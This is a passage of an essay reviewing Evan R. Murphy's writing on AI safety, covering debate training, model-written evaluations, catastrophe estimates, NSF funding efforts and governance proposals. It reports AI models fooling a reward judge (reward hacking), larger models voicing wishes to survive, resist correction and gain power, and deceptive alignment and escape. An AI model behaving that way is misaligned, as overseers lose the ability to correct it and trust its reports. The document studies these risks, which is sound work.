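In the closest test of Murphy's suggestion that debate could train the main AI, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge that decided its rewards (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

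Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's replies. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. Debate also took longer to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues, like Elasky and colleagues, studied problems with known answers so that they could measure success. Their results support Murphy's view that debate deserved more attention, but they can't show whether it would reveal knowledge that people have no means of checking.

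### Warning signs in model-written tests

In late 2022 Murphy also wrote about what existing models could do. In October he shared a linkpost on language models that improve themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) followed two months later. The researchers had language models write many test questions, such as whether the model being tested would mind being shut down. Crowdworkers who checked the questions agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

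Murphy called most of the results "quite distressing from a safety perspective". Larger models, and models with more RLHF, more often gave answers that expressed a wish to survive, keep their present goals, and gain resources and power. They also seemed more willing to coordinate with other AIs and to value the distant future. He asked whether the charts could support a provisional safety limit, such as that wide deployment is relatively safe for models with fewer than ten billion parameters and fewer than 250 RLHF steps. Going by these results alone, he thought a world with huge numbers of ten-billion-parameter models would be much safer than one with even a few models ten times larger. He added that new experiments could quickly change this assessment.

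One of the charts already fitted the idea badly. In one test, corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, dipped at around 13 billion parameters but recovered by about 32 billion, where models with little RLHF scored higher than ever. Murphy asked why, and whether training a model directly for corrigibility would be safer. Another commenter objected to the whole approach, arguing that a large model might be harmless and a small one dangerous, so it would be better to examine what each model believes.

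Many readers took the paper as evidence against RLHF. Murphy thought it just as important that models without any RLHF gave much the same worrying answers once they were large enough. If so, developers couldn't solve the problem by dropping RLHF. The paper partly supported his reading, but it may not hold for other companies' models. A commenter ran one of the tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on OpenAI's models. The base models agreed with the user about half the time, while the two newest fine-tuned models agreed about 94% of the time.

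On 10 February 2023 Murphy added a correction saying he had overlooked that all or most of the prompts were laid out as a conversation between a human and an "Assistant". A base model continues whatever text it receives, so the results showed what it wrote for that character, not how it would behave in general. He credited the commenter nostalgebraist with the point and said he still endorsed much of what he had written.

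The correction undermines the proposed limits more than it undermines the worry. People mostly use these models as assistants, so it matters if the assistant character says it wants power. One of the researchers also defended the prompt on the grounds that it told the model so little that the answers showed what sort of assistant the model produced by default. But if a different prompt can bring out a different character, a safe score for one character at ten billion parameters is little evidence about the model as a whole. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* describes a later check of the paper's questions on advanced AI risk, which found various problems that could make the results unreliable.

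Murphy was more hopeful about pretraining with human feedback, which applies people's preferences from the start of training rather than at the end. He had wondered for some time whether this was possible and found the first results encouraging. But developers would have to label an entire training corpus and train a model from scratch, which costs far more than fine-tuning. He suggested that they fine-tune prototypes to work out what to reward, then pretrain with feedback once to produce a safer final version. He took cost seriously when thinking about real companies, although he had dismissed it as an objection to debate in the ELK story.

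### His estimates of catastrophe

In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that seem to date from 2023, Murphy estimated the chance of "massively catastrophic misalignment" from AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). He put it at under 20% if OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic built AGI first, because all three seemed relatively cautious. That would also be his overall estimate if that company could then stop everyone else from building AGI. If a less cautious developer overtook them, or if many others built AGI after the first, he put the chance above 50%, and perhaps between 75% and 90%.

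He thought it likely that one of the three would be first, but was highly uncertain whether it could stop the rest. So his overall estimate depends heavily on a probability he didn't give. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20% if others are stopped and 80% if they aren't. A 50% chance of stopping them gives a total risk of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%. If the chance of stopping them is 20%, the total rises to 68%. He didn't say how a company would prevent AGI projects around the world, or what would keep a company with that much power safe.

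He also didn't show how he reached the higher figures, but repeated attempts could produce them even if every developer were as careful as the first. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79% after seven attempts and 89% after ten. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because companies copy one another's methods and a safety technique that worked once might work again.

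Murphy stressed that 20% was far too high, and that even a 1% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. If the public learned that a particle accelerator or a biotechnology project carried such a risk, he expected people to demand that it stop until it could go ahead safely. He thought they would be right, provided there was a way to coordinate a halt.

His relative confidence in the leading companies rested partly on their access to the models. He gave significant weight to the possibility that people training AGI, or something close to it, would see ways to align it that theorists could not. This made him sympathetic to Anthropic's empirical approach to safety. He would also have felt safer with Anthropic in the lead than OpenAI, because Anthropic had recently hired one of the people who coined the term "deceptive alignment", his main worry. He admitted he knew less about OpenAI's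 team.

A deceptively aligned model would behave well in front of the people who train it, so working close to the model helps only if they can tell what lies behind its behaviour. Murphy's own experiment on planning ahead had shown how hard that is.

He had similar doubts about learning from public use. He wrote that tens of millions of users would be very good at finding a model's faults, but asked whether OpenAI could fix a dangerous one, or block access, before it did harm.

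Competition was the other threat to his lower estimate. Murphy had expected any race to be between DeepMind and OpenAI, and hoped the two would also cooperate. Instead he saw Google speeding up to protect its search and advertising business from OpenAI's products, and it seemed to him to have little interest in AGI for its own sake. He first called Google the "engine of competition". After another user objected, he agreed that the competition was already under way, but said that Google was intensifying it.

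## What has he wanted governments and the public to do?

On the forums, Murphy has mainly wanted governments to pay for AI safety research and take catastrophic risks seriously. He has written little there about which laws he wants, but the papers he has co-authored since 2024 are more specific.

### Asking the NSF for money

In the post *Action*, on 19 January 2022, Murphy asked readers to help persuade the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to choose AI safety as a topic for its Convergence Accelerator. The NSF is a federal agency that funds research, mostly at universities, and the accelerator is a programme that pays teams from several disciplines to work on a practical problem.

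The NSF gets ideas for these topics from the public. On 13 December 2021, it issued a request for information that sought topics rather than research proposals, with replies due by 28 February. Anyone could fill in an online form describing a societal need, the disciplines and partners required to meet it, and results achievable in three years. The agency planned to talk to up to 12 respondents, pay for workshops on the best ideas, and then choose the topics for 2023.

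Murphy's post quoted an email from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher who had benefited from an earlier round. She wrote that a large group had coordinated its replies to the same request a couple of years before. She said this had led the NSF to pick disinformation as one of two topics for 2021, and that $9 million in grants had followed. The NSF did fund 12 teams on that topic, though its own account doesn't mention a campaign. Dori-Hacohen added that even a failed attempt might make NSF programme managers see AI safety as more important.

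Murphy also addressed the fear that talking to governments about AI could backfire. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who had recently asked people to consult him before trying to persuade national security officials. Murphy replied that this campaign sought only research grants, which were unlikely to affect policy or regulation directly, and that the NSF had a reputation for handling research questions thoughtfully.

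Most of the critics, however, worried about the research field. One commenter wrote that at least four groups of private funders were already struggling to find enough good applicants. NSF grants took more than six months to arrive, and the reviewers might not understand the problem. The money could end up with academics who relabelled their existing work as "safety". Murphy accepted that some of the money would be wasted, but thought the chance of more good research was worth it. He also argued that the surplus of private money might not last.

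The commenter then asked for numbers. The NSF spent about $8.5 billion a year, and only $12.5 million, or about 0.15% of the total, went to this programme. Even 2% of the agency's budget would be $170 million, and the commenter was confident that private donors could cover that if the proposals were good. The commenter thought donors would run short only if they lost interest in AI safety, probably for good reasons. Murphy turned out to be right about the surplus. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become a major donor to AI safety, went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to arguments about AI. But $12.5 million would have replaced only a small part of the lost funding.

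Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought NSF involvement would probably do more harm than good. When Murphy asked why, Habryka gave what he called a very rough outline of his reasons. Everyone he had talked to who had taken government money seemed to regret it, because it had distorted their research. He believed agencies like the NSF had derailed whole fields, including nanotechnology, by changing researchers' incentives. He also expected the money to attract hostile and disruptive people. He suspected that prestigious research on the dangers of AGI might encourage countries or companies to race toward it, though he said he was still confused about this.

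As a compromise, Murphy suggested that the group ask the NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability. Most alignment researchers considered it useful, and he thought it was concrete enough to be hard to dilute. This was a good answer to the worry about relabelled research, but it didn't address Habryka's complaint about incentives, which would apply to any topic. Murphy also acknowledged that some of the scepticism about academia ruled out any reply to the NSF.

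### What the NSF funded instead

The NSF chose three other topics for 2023: fair access to water, chemical sensors, and designs inspired by biology.

The NSF set up a programme for AI safety soon afterwards. It published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February 2023 and announced $10.9 million in awards on 31 October. There is no sign that the 2022 campaign contributed to this. The NSF ran the programme with two private funders. One of them, Open Philanthropy, gave $5 million for it and was among the donors who, according to Murphy's critics, already had plenty of money.

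The NSF listed 11 winning projects. Most aimed to make robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning safer, often with mathematical guarantees. A Harvard project on the near-term and long-term safety of generative AI came closer to Murphy's concerns, but none of the summaries mentions interpretability. The critic who expected the money to go to academics in neighbouring fields was largely right. The work still has value, since self-driving cars need to be safe too. The programme's last deadline was in January 2024.

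In 2026 the NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched AI Forge, whose three themes are interpretability, AI control (keeping a model's behaviour within limits that people can verify) and resistance to deliberate attack. Universities will lead projects on 15 research challenges, with help from AI companies. The organisers plan to revise the challenges every six months. The programme again began by asking researchers for information, and a LessWrong post, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, passed on the request. GovSignals' undated page *About AI Forge* reported 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

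This is close to what Murphy proposed in his compromise, but AI Forge's purpose is to serve national security. Its organisers expect the research to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. Habryka had worried about this connection between safety research and a race, although more reliable military AI could also prevent accidents.

### A bill on catastrophic risk

On 4 July 2022 Murphy shared a press release about a bipartisan Senate bill on catastrophic risks. The release mentioned preventing AI from being "abused", and he wondered whether the senators had thought about misalignment or only about misuse.

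A commenter found another press release that mentioned "AI systems gone awry" and took this to mean that the senators had misalignment in mind. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* uses both phrases. A second commenter doubted that the senators' view of AI was anything like Yudkowsky's. A third replied that nearly all the government documents they knew of on such risks cited people like the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose views are fairly close to Yudkowsky's.

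Murphy hadn't been able to find the text of the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, which would have settled much of this. When introduced on 23 June, the bill already covered "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". That wording includes both misuse and misalignment, though it doesn't name AI.

Another reply advised readers not to organise a public campaign for now, because it was hard to know what would help and the people drafting the bill knew about the community and could ask for its assistance. Murphy's post had asked only for the text, so the reply was warning against repeating January's approach. Others did campaign in public. Carson and Rogers (2022), who as former members of Congress were better placed to make the case than forum users, urged their old colleagues to pass the bill as soon as possible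 and argued that it would help the Defense Department understand the threats it faced.

The separate bill got no further than the committee, but a revised version became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence act. The original bill would have had the president set up a committee of senior officials. Under the final version, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, coordinate the assessment. They had a year to report to Congress and must report again every ten years. They must also add a plan for looking after civilians in a catastrophe to existing federal emergency plans, then test it in an exercise. These provisions give the secretary no new authority except to coordinate this work.

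The main public result so far is a study by the research organisation RAND. According to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (13 November 2024), the study came out about two weeks before that article, which makes it roughly ten months late. There is no obvious public sign of the civilian plan or the exercise.

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined AI alongside asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They gave probabilities for some of these, such as an annual chance of about 6.7 in 100,000 for a supereruption, or 0.2% over the 30 years Congress had asked about. They gave no number for AI, calling the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on human decisions and there is little data or rigorous modelling. The government's assessment did include misalignment, listing "unaligned artificial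 general intelligence" separately from AI's effects on other risks.

Their options for reducing the risk included pausing AI development until safety protocols exist, having humans oversee important decisions, and being able to withdraw a system that causes harm. But they advised governments to develop plans once the evidence about a risk is adequate, and by their own account the evidence on AI is poor. They softened this by recommending that planners also adapt to uncertainties nobody can resolve. The next report isn't due until December 2033, which is a long time to wait when the technology changes every few months.

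### Two dangers at once

Murphy returned to public persuasion in a 25-minute talk for newcomers at EA Summit Vancouver, which he posted on 2 October 2025 as *AI Risk: Can We Thread the Needle?* He described three possible futures:

1. progress in AI stalls, which may buy time for safety and governance work;
2. AI advances rapidly and alignment fails, so that a misaligned superintelligence threatens human survival;
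3. AI advances rapidly and alignment succeeds, but only for the few people who control it, who gain permanent power over everyone else.

To explain the second, he borrowed an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old in charge of a trillion-dollar company has to hire an adult to run it, but has no good way to tell which applicants are trustworthy. Murphy also argued that people couldn't simply switch AI off once they had come to depend on it.

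The third future is the larger change from his earlier writing, which concentrated on misalignment. He now thought that discussion of AI safety had focused somewhat too much on misalignment and too little on the concentration of power, though he acknowledged that the idea was not new. A would-be dictator needs a model that does exactly what its operators want, and such a model counts as aligned by the usual definition.

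His solutions included interpretability, compute governance (controls on the chips used to train large models) and international coordination. He distinguished measures that help with both dangers from measures aimed at one, and admitted that this part of the talk could have been more comprehensive. The effect of each measure depends heavily on who controls it. Interpretability could reveal that a model is planning to escape, but a company's owner could also use it to confirm that the model will obey orders human employees would refuse. Independent auditors could use the same tools to look for a secret loyalty to that owner, if the company gave them access.

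If a government uses compute governance to let only a few companies train the largest models, there will be fewer careless attempts, but those companies will have less competition. A limit that also binds the leading companies avoids this but slows everyone down. Murphy's most hopeful risk estimate has the same problem, because it relied on one company stopping all the others, which would take the kind of power he warned about in the talk.

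International coordination looks most promising in theory. If countries can inspect one another's data centres, each has less reason to race and less chance of gaining a decisive lead in secret. But Murphy had recently become most pessimistic about this area.

In a brief note in *Evan R. Murphy's Shortform* from February 2025, Murphy wrote that in 2023 governments were beginning to recognize AI risk, but researchers outside the leading companies struggled to get access to relevant models. Now governance looked "bleak" after the AI Action Summit, an international meeting held in Paris that month, but technical research looked easier because more developers were releasing their models' weights. A commenter thought Murphy overstated the problem with governance. The commenter agreed that strong agreements between the US and China, or serious national regulation in the US, looked unlikely, but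 said people could still improve companies' policies or prepare for a warning shot (an accident alarming enough to change minds).

The spread of open weights is another example of the conflict in his talk. It helps independent researchers and makes it harder for a few companies to monopolise AI, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

In another note, Murphy gave a technical reason to slow the race. He thought outer alignment had turned out easier than expected, because language models are good at understanding what people mean. He saw the main remaining difficulty as developers having to supervise AI agents without enough time or ability to do it well, which he blamed on competition. If he was right, an agreement to slow down would directly solve part of the alignment problem. It would not solve inner alignment, including deceptive alignment, which he still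 called a huge unsolved problem.

### Persuading the public

Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that investigating and exposing worrying AI incidents could be the most effective way to build support for safety standards and regulation. Murphy called this an "interesting idea" and said he could see why it might be important. He mentioned *Malla*, which searched the dark web and found hundreds of malicious services built on language models.

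His example is a case of misuse, and such cases may build support for rules against criminals without making anyone more worried about misalignment. Incidents in which an AI agent acts against its developers' wishes would be more relevant, and some have since led to calls for new laws. After a series of containment failures, a director at the Institute for Law & AI argued that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient and that the government should make incident reporting mandatory. But he already specialized in AI law, so this is little evidence that incidents persuade the wider public.

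In March 2023, after months of rapid change in AI, Murphy thought it was a good time for public intellectuals to update their views. He looked for a recent statement by the psychologist Steven Pinker, a well-known sceptic, and shared a February interview from the *Harvard Gazette* in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI*. Pinker called the idea of AGI "incoherent". He saw intelligence as a set of algorithms for particular kinds of problems, and thought machines would probably always do some things worse than people. Pinker didn't discuss extinction, but Murphy inferred that he considered the risk very low.

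The inference was correct. In a statement that month in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker dismissed the whole discussion as a chain of dubious assumptions, cut off from biology, psychology and the history of technology. This objection is broader than the one Murphy had found, and it needs a separate answer because an AI could be dangerous without being better than people at everything.

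The commenters on Murphy's post didn't offer one. One gave up on the interview partway through. Another replied that general machines, meaning computers that can run any program, had existed for over 70 years. But Pinker could accept that and still say somebody has to find the programs. A third made the better argument that language models were already doing things Pinker had dismissed, such as switching between Indonesian and Spanish in conversation. This commenter felt it was irresponsible for someone so prominent to play down the danger.

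### The governance papers

Murphy's most specific demands are in his co-authored papers, mainly *Affirmative Safety* (2024), written with Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and others. It proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that the risk stays below limits set by a regulator, much as nuclear plant operators do. The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and from the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Interpretability, which Murphy had already argued for, thus becomes one of several sources of evidence. The proposal also gives practical form to his remark that the public would want to stop any project with a 1% chance of causing human extinction. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and his Berkeley colleagues considered where to set such limits. His forum posts had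 asked governments to fund research and study the danger, whereas *Affirmative Safety* would have them stop a project until its developer makes a convincing case that it is safe. This difference matters most when nobody can estimate the risk. RAND's researchers treated the lack of evidence on AI as a reason to do more research before detailed planning, but under Murphy's proposal it would be a reason to stop the project.
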